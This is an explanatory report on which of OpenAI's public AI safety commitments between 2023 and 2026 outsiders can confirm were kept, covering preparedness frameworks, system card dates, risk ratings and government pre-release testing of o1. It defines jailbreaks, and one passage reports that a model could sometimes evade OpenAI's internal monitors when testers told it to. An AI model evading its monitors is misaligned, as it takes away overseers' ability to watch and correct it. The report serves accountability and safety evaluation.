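# Safety commitments OpenAI demonstrably kept, 2023 to 2026

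## What OpenAI promised, and how to tell whether a promise was kept

Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, made a series of public promises about the safety of its artificial intelligence (AI) models. It said it would test them for dangerous abilities, report the results, let government experts examine new models, and hold back any model whose safeguards fell short. For most of that time, these promises were largely voluntary. OpenAI broke some of them, which critics have written a good deal about, and kept others. Some of the promises it kept left evidence that outsiders can check.

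Calling a promise "demonstrably kept" means that OpenAI published it before the act it covers, and that public evidence is enough to establish whether the act took place. The judgment therefore depends heavily on exact wording and dates.

### Pledges and first rules, 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies, including OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text. The companies promised "internal and external red-teaming", in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it can do, with particular attention to biological, chemical and cyber risks. They promised to share information about dangers with governments and one another, to guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), to reward outsiders who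 report flaws, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated images and sound. They also promised to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope", covering safety evaluations, limitations, societal risks and the results of adversarial testing. The last two commitments were to research societal risks and to use AI against problems such as cancer and climate change.

Where these commitments mention particular models, they cover only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which in July 2023 meant more powerful than GPT-4 and its rivals. A company could release a weaker model without a report and still keep the commitments. The companies also intended the commitments to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Fortune (2023) pointed out on the day they were announced that the pledges did not specify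 who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

OpenAI's own rules followed five months later and were far more specific. On 18 December 2023 OpenAI (2023) issued the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which set out how it would measure dangerous capabilities and what it had to do at each level of danger. The framework covered four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act, copy itself or do AI research without people. OpenAI would rate a model low, medium, high or critical in each category.

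On the CBRN scale, for example, a model is rated medium if it meaningfully helps existing experts create a known threat. It is rated high if it gives that help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, or enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat. It is rated critical if it enables an expert to develop a threat comparable to the most dangerous class of biological agents, enables anyone to create a known threat, or can carry out the whole process through laboratory tools without human help.

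OpenAI promised to rate each model twice. The "pre-mitigation" rating would come from testing versions without safeguards, including versions trained for the misuse being tested, and the "post-mitigation" rating would come from running the same tests on the model with its safeguards in place. OpenAI could deploy only models with a post-mitigation score of "medium" or below, and could further develop only those at "high" or below. It also promised to keep the ratings in a regularly updated table, the Preparedness scorecard, and to repeat the tests as often as needed, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. In the White House commitments, OpenAI had already explicitly promised to publish safety evaluations.

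The 2023 framework also included promises about accountability. Qualified, independent third parties would audit the scorecard evaluations, governments and outside researchers would continue to get access for testing, and an internal advisory group would call for safety drills, with a recommended minimum of one a year. The audit promise had no deadline. Audits would happen at a pace set by the advisory group, or when OpenAI's leadership or board asked for them, so an outsider who found no audits could not identify a date on which OpenAI had broken the promise.

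In May 2024, governments and companies met in Seoul for the second in a series of international AI summits. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records what sixteen organisations agreed to. Each agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep it below those thresholds. They also agreed to explain publicly any change in their approach.

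OpenAI had little to do to meet the first of these terms. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI (2024) described the commitments as "aligning with steps we have already taken" and pointed to the framework it had published the previous December. Because that first framework came before the promise, its publication does not test OpenAI's good faith and cannot count as a Seoul promise kept. The promises to apply thresholds and to explain changes are a better test because they governed OpenAI's later conduct.

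Three months later the promise of government access became more specific. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, an announcement of 29 August 2024 by the US standards agency, describes a memorandum of understanding under which the US institute would receive OpenAI's major new models "prior to and following their public release". The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that such memoranda are not legally binding. The announcement also sets no minimum testing period and gives the government no power to stop a release. OpenAI could therefore keep this promise by handing over a model shortly before launch.

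OpenAI and other large companies had already agreed to voluntary safety testing at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government*. Under the American agreement, the US institute planned to give OpenAI feedback on its models in close collaboration with the UK AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025.

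### The framework since April 2025

OpenAI replaced its rules on 15 April 2025 with the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). This version covers only "severe harm", which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Its three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and into its ordinary usage policies. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research topics that also includes a model's ability to underperform deliberately in tests.

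OpenAI dropped the low and medium ratings, saying they had played no operational part in the work. The two remaining thresholds are High, for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for models that could open routes with no ready precedent. In biology, the High threshold depends on novice uplift, which is how much a model helps someone with only a basic technical background create a known threat, compared with what that person could do with the tools available in 2021. In cybersecurity, a High model removes existing bottlenecks, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. In self-improvement, a High model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with those researchers' position in 2024.

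| Level | Version 1 (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Low and medium | OpenAI may deploy the model and continue developing it. | These levels no longer exist. |
| High | OpenAI may continue development under hardened security, but may not deploy until safeguards bring the rating down to medium. | OpenAI must apply security controls during development, and may not deploy until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. |
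| Critical | OpenAI may not continue to build up capabilities until safeguards bring the rating down to high. Work that improves safety may go on. | OpenAI needs sufficient safeguards during development as well, and must halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. |

The High row changed because OpenAI changed how it assesses safeguards. Under the first version, OpenAI would rerun its capability tests on the model with safeguards, and a lower score meant a lower rating. By 2025 it called that approach flawed. It now writes a Capabilities Report on what the model can do, which includes tests on a version that almost never refuses (a "helpful-only" model), because a determined attacker may get past refusals. It also writes a Safeguards Report, which covers how severe harm could occur, the protection against each kind, the evidence that the protection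 works, and the remaining risk. Much of that evidence concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer what it should refuse. The most serious is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many kinds of forbidden request. OpenAI can also rely on monitoring its users or restricting access to people it trusts.

The revision is an improvement in engineering terms, since a model that refuses a test question still has the underlying ability. It is only partly an improvement for outsiders who want to check compliance. A rule against releasing anything above "medium" sets a clear limit, whereas OpenAI itself judges whether its product meets the "sufficiently minimize" standard. Fortune (2025) reported that the revision divided safety experts.

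OpenAI also changed the definitions, sometimes making them stricter. Under the 2023 text, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws reached the critical level in cybersecurity only if it could do so "across all software projects". The 2025 text requires this only for "many hardened real-world critical systems", so a less capable model can now trigger the strictest duties.

Duties at the High level also vary by category. For biology, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before external release, as well as security controls. For cybersecurity, it must also guard against harmful actions by the model itself before large-scale internal use. For self-improvement, the table of duties lists only security controls.

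OpenAI's promise at the Critical level is to "halt", but OpenAI itself writes the standard for ending the halt. In April 2025 it stated that it had no Critical model and expected to update the framework before it had one. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced its first Critical model, which met the threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a revision of the framework was under way. The April 2025 text is therefore the prior promise for judging what OpenAI did with that model.

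One clause allows OpenAI to relax its own safeguard requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Lowering its requirements would therefore not by itself be a breach, but doing so without telling the public would be.

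The division of authority has hardly changed between versions of the framework. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints for one-year terms, reviews the reports. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate. The leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the decision and may act without the group, which under the framework has no power to "filibuster". The board can reverse the leadership's decisions. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds that the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. No outsider has a vote. Employees may raise suspected violations or ask for a summary of the group's recommendations, but the public depends on what OpenAI chooses to release.

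For major deployments, OpenAI promised to publish the scope of its testing, the capability evaluations in each Tracked Category and its reasons for deploying, along with the safeguards if a model is beyond the High threshold. It may redact or summarise this information to protect safety or intellectual property. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new rules, states the promise more plainly, saying the company would "continue to publish our Preparedness findings with each frontier model release". OpenAI usually does this in a system card, a document on a model's tests and safeguards that normally appears at release. Because a missing or late system card is easy to spot, this is one of the most testable promises OpenAI has made. The promise of outside testing is weaker, since OpenAI will work with third parties to evaluate a model's capabilities only if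 it decides that deeper testing is warranted, and then only "when available and feasible".

### Promises that became law

By 2026 some of these commitments were no longer voluntary. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to TensorFeed. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and a code of practice describes how they can comply. Tech Jacks Solutions gave the compliance deadline as 2 August 2026 and the maximum penalty as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

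OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released on 28 May 2026, is both its formal safety framework under the Californian act and the public summary of the one it keeps for the European code. Two OpenAI companies share responsibility for it, one for the United States and an Irish one for the European Union. The document sorts risks into three tiers, and for biological weapons and cyberattacks the upper two largely repeat the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework. Its scope is wider, however, because its definition of systemic risk includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the threshold for "severe harm" in that framework. It also covers harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion risk that OpenAI had dropped a year before, though OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory.

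Several older promises now have a legal counterpart, including the Seoul pledge to publish a safety framework, the White House pledge to report on new models, and the pledge to protect model weights. OpenAI's model reports also serve as the "Transparency Reports" under the Californian act. OpenAI also commits to report serious incidents to the authorities where the law requires it, to publish material changes to the document and its reasons for them within 30 days, and to reassess the whole document at least once a year. OpenAI could argue that parts of the White House commitments have lapsed, because the signatories meant them to last only until regulation arrived.

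In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI does not commit to early access for CAISI and UK AISI, and writes only that it "may" seek outside experts' input. The Preparedness Framework also remains a company policy. OpenAI (2026) described it as the foundation of its approach and as including practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". The boundary between company policy and legal requirement may move again. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI proposed a federal framework in June 2026 that would codify recent and pending state laws, including California's.

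Publishing a report under threat of a fine shows that a company obeys the law, but gives little evidence that it keeps voluntary promises. OpenAI's decision to treat ChatGPT Agent as a High biological risk tests a voluntary promise, because OpenAI made it in July 2025, before SB 53 became law. The Critical rating of September 2026 is a mixed case. By then OpenAI had committed, in a document meant to satisfy regulators, not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeded acceptable levels, but only its own rules required it to halt development.

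### Four questions

Any claim that OpenAI kept a safety promise can be put to the same test:

1. Had OpenAI published a promise before it acted, in words that some possible conduct would have broken?
2. What did OpenAI actually do, and when?
3. Who outside OpenAI can confirm it?
4. What did it cost the company in time, money or product?

Evidence that a promise was kept can be stronger or weaker. If OpenAI promises to publish something, any reader can check that the document exists, but not that the test results in it are true. A government institute's statement that it tested a model before release is stronger evidence than OpenAI's statement that the institute did so. Keeping a promise that is easy to keep gives little reason to expect OpenAI to keep one when the resulting delay would lose it customers to a competitor.

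The seventh White House commitment includes the sentence "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams." This promise came before the conduct it would be judged by, but no conduct would clearly break it. A company could dissolve one safety team, add two people to another, and claim to have empowered the second. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had to devise their own yes-or-no criteria before they could audit such pledges in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Without an agreed sign of success or failure, outsiders can't confirm that a company kept its promise, and the company can do as little as it likes to meet it.

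A good act is not a kept promise if OpenAI never promised it. In its progress report of February 2025, OpenAI named itself a founding partner of ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a new non-profit that builds freely accessible tools for online safety. Its partners can confirm this, and it may well have done more good than some of the reports OpenAI had committed to write. But OpenAI had not said beforehand that it would found or fund such a body, and nobody could have accused it of bad faith if it had stayed out. Its role in ROOST is therefore evidence of goodwill, but not of whether it does what it says. The progress report makes it easy to confuse good acts with kept promises, because OpenAI presented it as an account of its voluntary commitments and listed a telephone number for reaching ChatGPT alongside system cards and government testing.

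## Published Preparedness scorecards and system cards

System cards are the easiest part of OpenAI's record to check, because anyone can look up whether a card exists and its date. Whether a card also fulfils a promise depends on what OpenAI had promised to publish by then.

### Whether OpenAI had promised to publish its ratings

OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), committed the company to "maintain" a frequently updated table of ratings, but not to publish it. The passage on who would see the results, headed "Internal visibility", gives the board and OpenAI's staff access to reports and decisions, with redactions. The document includes a sample scorecard with invented ratings, and some critics concluded that OpenAI had promised the public a real one. They may well have been right about OpenAI's intentions, but the text allowed the company to keep every rating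 to itself.

The duty to publish came from the reporting pledge in the White House commitments of July 2023. The pledge sets no deadline for the reports, does not require a rating, and lets companies leave out findings on dangerous capabilities that they could not responsibly disclose. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) that sharing the card, including the Preparedness tests, was consistent with those commitments. It could have argued that the commitments did not cover GPT-4o because the model did not go beyond the industry frontier. OpenAI described GPT-4o as level with its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, on English text and code, and better mainly in vision, audio and other languages.

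OpenAI did not say when it would publish system cards until 15 April 2025, when it promised to continue publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". This implies that a card should arrive with the model. OpenAI cited GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5 as precedents. The framework issued the same day is looser, promising information about "major deployments" without giving a date. A card that came months after its model in 2024 therefore broke no published deadline, but releasing a frontier model without a card after 15 April 2025 would have broken OpenAI's promise.

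### The o1 scorecard

OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, on 5 December 2024. The o1 System Card (OpenAI, 2024), published the same day, shows how a scorecard worked. The top of the scorecard lists the four possible ratings and the rule that OpenAI could deploy only models rated medium or below after mitigation.

OpenAI's Preparedness team ran tests in each of the four risk categories. It called these "indicators" because each linked a range of scores to a possible risk level. When a score reached or approached the threshold for a higher level, the Safety Advisory Group studied the data further before deciding the rating. The team tested research versions of o1 that lacked the final safety training ("pre-mitigation") and a nearly finished version that had it ("post-mitigation").

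| Category | Before mitigation | After mitigation | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Low | With 12 attempts at each task, o1 solved 46% of high-school, 13% of university and 13% of professional hacking challenges. |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium | Medium | o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but could not give non-experts the laboratory skills they lack. |
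| Persuasion | Medium | Medium | Readers rated an argument by o1 above a randomly chosen human one roughly 80 to 90% of the time. |
| Model autonomy | Low | Low | o1 failed the main tests of acquiring resources, though it passed many of their component steps. |

The two columns of ratings are identical because the Safety Advisory Group chose, out of caution, to give o1 no credit for its safeguards. o1 would therefore have passed the deployment rule with no safety training. The same was true of OpenAI's other models at the time. In the April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology. The rule against deploying a high-risk model had therefore never prevented a release, so the 2024 scorecards cannot show whether OpenAI would have withheld a model to comply with it.

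The biological rating depended heavily on judgment. OpenAI asked 46 biology experts to compare the pre-mitigation model's answers with those of other experts. They preferred the model's answers in 75% of comparisons on accuracy and 80% on how easily someone could carry out the procedure in a laboratory. Six biologists then worked with o1 for a week, and all of them found that it helped them beyond what the internet offered. However, on open-ended questions about failed laboratory protocols, o1 scored below the median human expert's 42%. Outside specialists also tried 34 scenarios for designing new chemical or biological threats, and rated 22 of them medium and 12 low.

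OpenAI would have had to rate o1 high if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or someone with only basic training to create a threat. The specialists found that o1 gave experts no significant help of the first sort beyond existing resources. OpenAI ruled out the second possibility by arguing that such work takes hands-on skill that a model cannot supply. That may have been right, but the biological tests listed in the card did not measure it. They consisted of question sets, computer tasks and sessions with experts, and none put novices in a laboratory.

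OpenAI also rated a slightly different model from the one it released. According to the web edition of the card, OpenAI ran the Preparedness tests and the outside red-teaming on a "near-final checkpoint", a version saved late in training. It trained the model further in following instructions and formatting answers before release. OpenAI judged that the earlier results still applied because the underlying model was the same. In the opening pages of the PDF edition, OpenAI (2024) gave only a general warning that figures for the released model might vary slightly.

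### When the cards appeared

The table below covers fifteen of OpenAI's main releases from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra. The gap is the number of days between a model's first release to customers and the publication of its card.

| Release | Released | Card published | Highest Preparedness rating in the card | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | Medium | 87 |
| o1-preview and o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | Medium | 0 |
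| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 5 December 2024 | Medium | 0 |
| Operator | 23 January 2025 | 23 January 2025 | Medium | 0 |
| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | 31 January 2025 | Medium | 0 |
| Deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | Medium | 23 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | Medium | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | None | No card |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | Below High | 0 |
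| ChatGPT Agent | 17 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 | High (biology) | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | High (biology) | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 12 November 2025 | High (biology) | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 | High (biology) | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 5 March 2026 | High (including cybersecurity) | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | Critical (cybersecurity) | 0 |

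OpenAI published twelve of the fifteen cards on the day of release. All seven releases after its promise of 15 April 2025 had a same-day card with Preparedness findings. Five of those seven came before 1 January 2026, when California's law began to require such reports, and these five are the best evidence that OpenAI kept the promise voluntarily.

Outsiders can confirm the dates without relying on OpenAI. For example, Semafor's news report *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) is dated 3 September, as is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card*, a trade site's summary, dates GPT-5.4's launch and its card to the same day in March 2026.

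GPT-4o had the longest delay. On launch day OpenAI announced only that the model did not score above medium in any category. In late July it added a short "risk scorecard" to the product page, with an overall rating of medium before and after mitigation. The system card, published on 8 August, included the ratings by category, which were low in three and borderline medium for persuasion. The overall rating was the highest of the four, according to an extract from The Verge in beSpacific's *OpenAI says its latest GPT-4o model is ‘medium’ risk*. Some of GPT-4o's writing samples swayed readers more than human-written text did, though the samples as a whole did not.

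OpenAI explained at launch that a later card would cover all of GPT-4o's inputs and outputs, including speech, which it was not yet releasing. Its testing schedule fits this explanation. More than 100 outside testers, speaking 45 languages between them, worked on successive versions from early March to late June 2024, and the last group tried the voice feature in the iPhone app. But this explains only why the voice results came later. People had been using GPT-4o for text and images since May, and the short scorecard that OpenAI posted in July was dated 8 May, five days before launch. OpenAI apparently had an overall rating by then and could have published the four ratings behind it.

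OpenAI first released deep research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the web and writes long reports, to subscribers on the $200-a-month plan. It published the system card 23 days later, the day it opened the tool to customers on cheaper plans. According to the card, OpenAI finished its safety testing and Preparedness evaluations before the first launch. If so, it delayed only the publication, and it seems to have treated the first stage as a limited release. Outsiders still had reason to want the card earlier, because the tool ran on a version of o3, a stronger model that OpenAI did not release under its own name until April.

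OpenAI never published a system card for GPT-4.1. It first sold the model only to software developers, and a spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get a card. When the model reached ChatGPT a month later, OpenAI's head of safety systems added that it did not surpass o3 in intelligence or introduce new ways of interacting with a model. OpenAI has a good defence based on the wording of its promises, because the White House commitments did not cover models behind the frontier and the promise of a card with each frontier model came a day after GPT-4.1's launch. OpenAI did not include GPT-4.1 in its list of precedents.

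The case still shows a weakness in the promise, because OpenAI decides which models are "frontier" and which deployments are "major". Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the rules cover a release when that is unclear. A company that wanted to avoid publishing could describe a capable model as minor. By 2026, however, OpenAI was also documenting variants and updates. On 22 September it added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the GPT-6 Astra card. Its online collection of cards, *Deployment safety*, also includes addenda for GPT-6.1 Terra and for an October update to Luna.

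OpenAI revises these later cards after publication. It changed the GPT-6 Astra card on three dates in September 2026 and logged the changes at the top. It corrected health scores that a faulty test set-up had distorted, expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, and removed a chart it thought confusing. A public log of corrections is good practice, but customers who read the card on launch day were relying on some figures that OpenAI replaced nearly three weeks later.

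### Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports

OpenAI stopped issuing scorecards in April 2025. When it announced the new framework, it described the Capabilities Report as the document "formerly known as" the Preparedness Scorecard, and also introduced a Safeguards Report. The audience changed as well as the name. The 2024 scorecards appeared at the top of public system cards. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's staff submit both reports to the Safety Advisory Group, and the public gets "information about" the results, which OpenAI may redact or summarise.

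In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does not promise to publish its full capabilities reports or Safeguards Reports, and it can keep them internal. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* incorrectly reported that OpenAI would publish both.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (4 May 2026) shows what replaced the scorecard. Its preparedness chapter covers the model's capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and the safeguards against biological and cyber misuse. OpenAI treated the model as High in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity, but wrote that it had no plausible chance of reaching the High threshold in self-improvement.

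The new format has a separate part on safeguards, where OpenAI can address how well they would withstand a determined attacker. The old format's two ratings for each model, one before and one after safety training, showed little about this. But the new format gives readers less detail about risk levels. Readers of the o1 card could see that the model was at medium for biology and low for cybersecurity, and could follow how those levels changed from one model to the next. With only two thresholds left, a model just short of High can receive the same verdict as one nowhere near it. OpenAI also no longer rates persuasion, one of the two categories in which o1 had reached medium.

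OpenAI has also applied the High label cautiously, which makes the ratings harder to interpret. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) treats the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology but states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI based GPT-5.5 Instant's cyber rating on tests at a much higher reasoning setting than customers would get. A High label may therefore mean that OpenAI found the capability or that it could not rule it out, and readers need the surrounding text to tell which.

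### What an outsider can check

Outsiders can learn only OpenAI's conclusion from a rating alone. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Verge that an internal team devised the Preparedness tests for GPT-4o, although outside testers also examined the model. OpenAI sets the thresholds and decides whether a result has crossed them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that the framework contains almost nothing about the tests themselves, so readers have to judge them from the system cards.

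Because OpenAI published both its risk definitions and its test scores, readers can check the ratings in the cards, and o1's rating for autonomy is open to challenge. Under the 2023 framework, a model reached medium if it could, with basic supporting software, carry out well-specified coding tasks in a small, self-contained code repository. o1 solved 41% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 from real software projects, yet OpenAI rated it low. OpenAI could answer that a model that fails more often than it succeeds has not mastered such tasks, and that a medium rating would not have stopped the release anyway.

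The card also gives enough detail to show where OpenAI's procedure may have biased the outcome. Nine specialists in radiological and nuclear weapons held 42 conversations with the pre-mitigation model and rated each one. They initially rated four high. OpenAI sent any conversation rated high or above to further experts, who lowered all four to medium or low. The card describes no second review for conversations initially rated low or medium, so the procedure was better suited to correcting ratings that were too high than ratings that were too low.

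How testers set up a model can matter as much as which test they choose. METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI, tested an earlier version of o1 on long tasks like those an autonomous agent would face. With a simple set-up, o1 appeared weaker than a model already on the market. After METR adapted the supporting software, o1 performed about as well as people given two hours for each task. METR attributed perhaps 70% of the remaining failures to spurious causes, such as the model misusing its tools, and did not consider its result a good upper limit on what o1 could do. OpenAI likewise described its own results as a lower bound. A low rating therefore means that testers did not find a capability, which doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

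Outsiders can rerun some of the tests, including SWE-bench Verified and BioLP-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory protocols, because these are public. Other important tests are not public, including a biological question set that OpenAI built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Withholding it keeps the answers out of models' training data. The estimates of dangerous capability also depend on model versions without safety training, which outsiders cannot obtain. There are good reasons to withhold both the questions and these models, but doing so means outsiders cannot reproduce the most important ratings without OpenAI's help.

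Comparing cards over time is also difficult. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI warned that readers should generally not compare its new safety scores directly with those in earlier cards, because the tests, grading and policies behind them change. The cards also describe a model mainly as it stood at launch. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* explained that OpenAI's later page of running results was meant to address this limitation.

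Researchers who have studied the documents share some of these doubts. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, compared eight release documents and governance frameworks from OpenAI and three rivals. He treated the cards as how companies answer publicly for a model, but noted that the most important evidence for a decision may stay inside the company. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined which actions the framework requires of OpenAI and which it only encourages or allows. If their conclusion is right, outsiders cannot tell from even an accurate rating what OpenAI must do next.

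The cards also include results that reflect badly on OpenAI's models. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant did significantly worse than its predecessor at avoiding gore and disallowed sexual content, and that its resistance to jailbreaks had declined, though it called the jailbreak results provisional. It disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to try. Critics and competitors can use such findings against the company, which is probably the main drawback of keeping this promise, apart from the staff time it takes. The drawback is modest, since a company can publish an unwelcome result and sell the model the same day.

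In 2023 OpenAI promised independent audits, without a deadline, in which the auditors would reproduce its findings or review its methods. These audits would make the ratings more credible. METR and another research group, Apollo Research, ran their own experiments on o1, which are useful but do not verify OpenAI's results. The American and British government institutes also tested a version of o1 before its release, and OpenAI left their findings out of the system card.

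## Early access for US and UK government testers

On 18 December 2024, thirteen days after OpenAI released o1, the American and British institutes published their own findings on the model. Their report is the clearest outside evidence that OpenAI kept its promise to give government testers access.

The institutes have used their access to test capabilities and safeguards. Capability testing measures what a model can do, often with some safeguards switched off, to estimate how much harm it could cause if misused. Safeguard testing measures how hard it is to make the protected product do something it should refuse. The o1 exercise tested capabilities, while most of the work OpenAI disclosed in 2025 tested safeguards.

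### The joint test of o1

The two institutes ran separate but complementary tests in three areas: cyberattacks, biology, and software and AI development. They gave OpenAI their findings before the release, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the American cyber tests, and others from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

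For comparison, the institutes ran the same tests on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all already on sale. If o1 did no better than these models, its release would add little to what an attacker could already buy.

In many of the tests described in the full technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), o1 worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it a description of the task and the available tools, ran o1's command in an isolated virtual environment, and sent back the result. This repeated until o1 finished or ran out of steps. The early version that OpenAI supplied often made mistakes in calling tools and formatting its output, so the testers tried it on practice tasks and adjusted their prompts and software. They then ran the full tests, fixed more faults, and ran everything again.

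| Area | Test | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | US: 40 public hacking challenges, ten attempts at each | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber | UK: tasks for a technical person without security training, ten attempts | 79% | 90% |
| Cyber | UK: tasks for someone with one to three years in security, ten attempts | 36% | 46% |
| AI development | US: improving machine-learning models, where 100% equals the best human result | 48% | 49% |
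| Software | UK: software engineering tasks | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK: finding information, using tools and solving problems | 57% | 58% |

On the American cyber test, o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. With so few challenges, the margin of error on each score was about eight percentage points. But o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that no other model solved. No model solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

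The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately, partly to reduce the risk that a model had seen them in training. It found o1 slightly behind the newer Claude model but within the margin of error. The report's summary of the cyber findings gives o1 a score of 46% on the harder tasks, but its detailed results and NIST's page both give 36%.

Only the American institute published its biology results. It gave o1 five of the eight groups of questions in LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice test about practical laboratory research. o1 scored below human experts in four groups and about level with them in the fifth, which was about reading tables in research papers. Access to ordinary bioinformatics software raised its scores on questions about DNA and protein sequences. When the testers asked each of 33 questions about molecular cloning 20 times and took the most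 common answer, o1 matched the experts. The institute said it remained uncertain what these results meant for real risks, because nobody had measured whether o1 helped people complete laboratory work. OpenAI's own tests had not measured this either.

The institutes found o1 about as capable overall as models already on the market, except that it did better at cryptography. This fits OpenAI's decision to rate o1 low for cybersecurity, but the institutes did not endorse that rating. They wrote that nobody should take their results as an indication of whether any system was "safe or appropriate for release". They also tested a version that did not have all of the safeguards in the public product.

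The test was also short. The institutes described "a limited period of access" without giving its length, and said a longer test with more resources would have supported clearer conclusions. UK AISI said it could not estimate the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities in the time it had. Both institutes spent far less on each task than a human specialist would have cost, so their scores may understate what a determined user could achieve.

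The o1 case does well on three of the four questions. OpenAI promised access in August and gave it before the December release, and two governments have confirmed this in their own publications. The case does less well on the fourth question, because OpenAI does not seem to have given up much to keep its promise. The institutes worked within a fixed period before the launch. Customers and outside researchers had to wait almost two weeks after the release to see the results.

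### Complaints about shorter tests

The Financial Times reported on 11 April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models, compared with months previously. According to the newspaper, testers of GPT-4 had six months, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Some people testing o3, which OpenAI released on 16 April, reportedly had less than a week.

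OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and that it tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. It also defended testing late checkpoints, which it called practically identical to the finished models.

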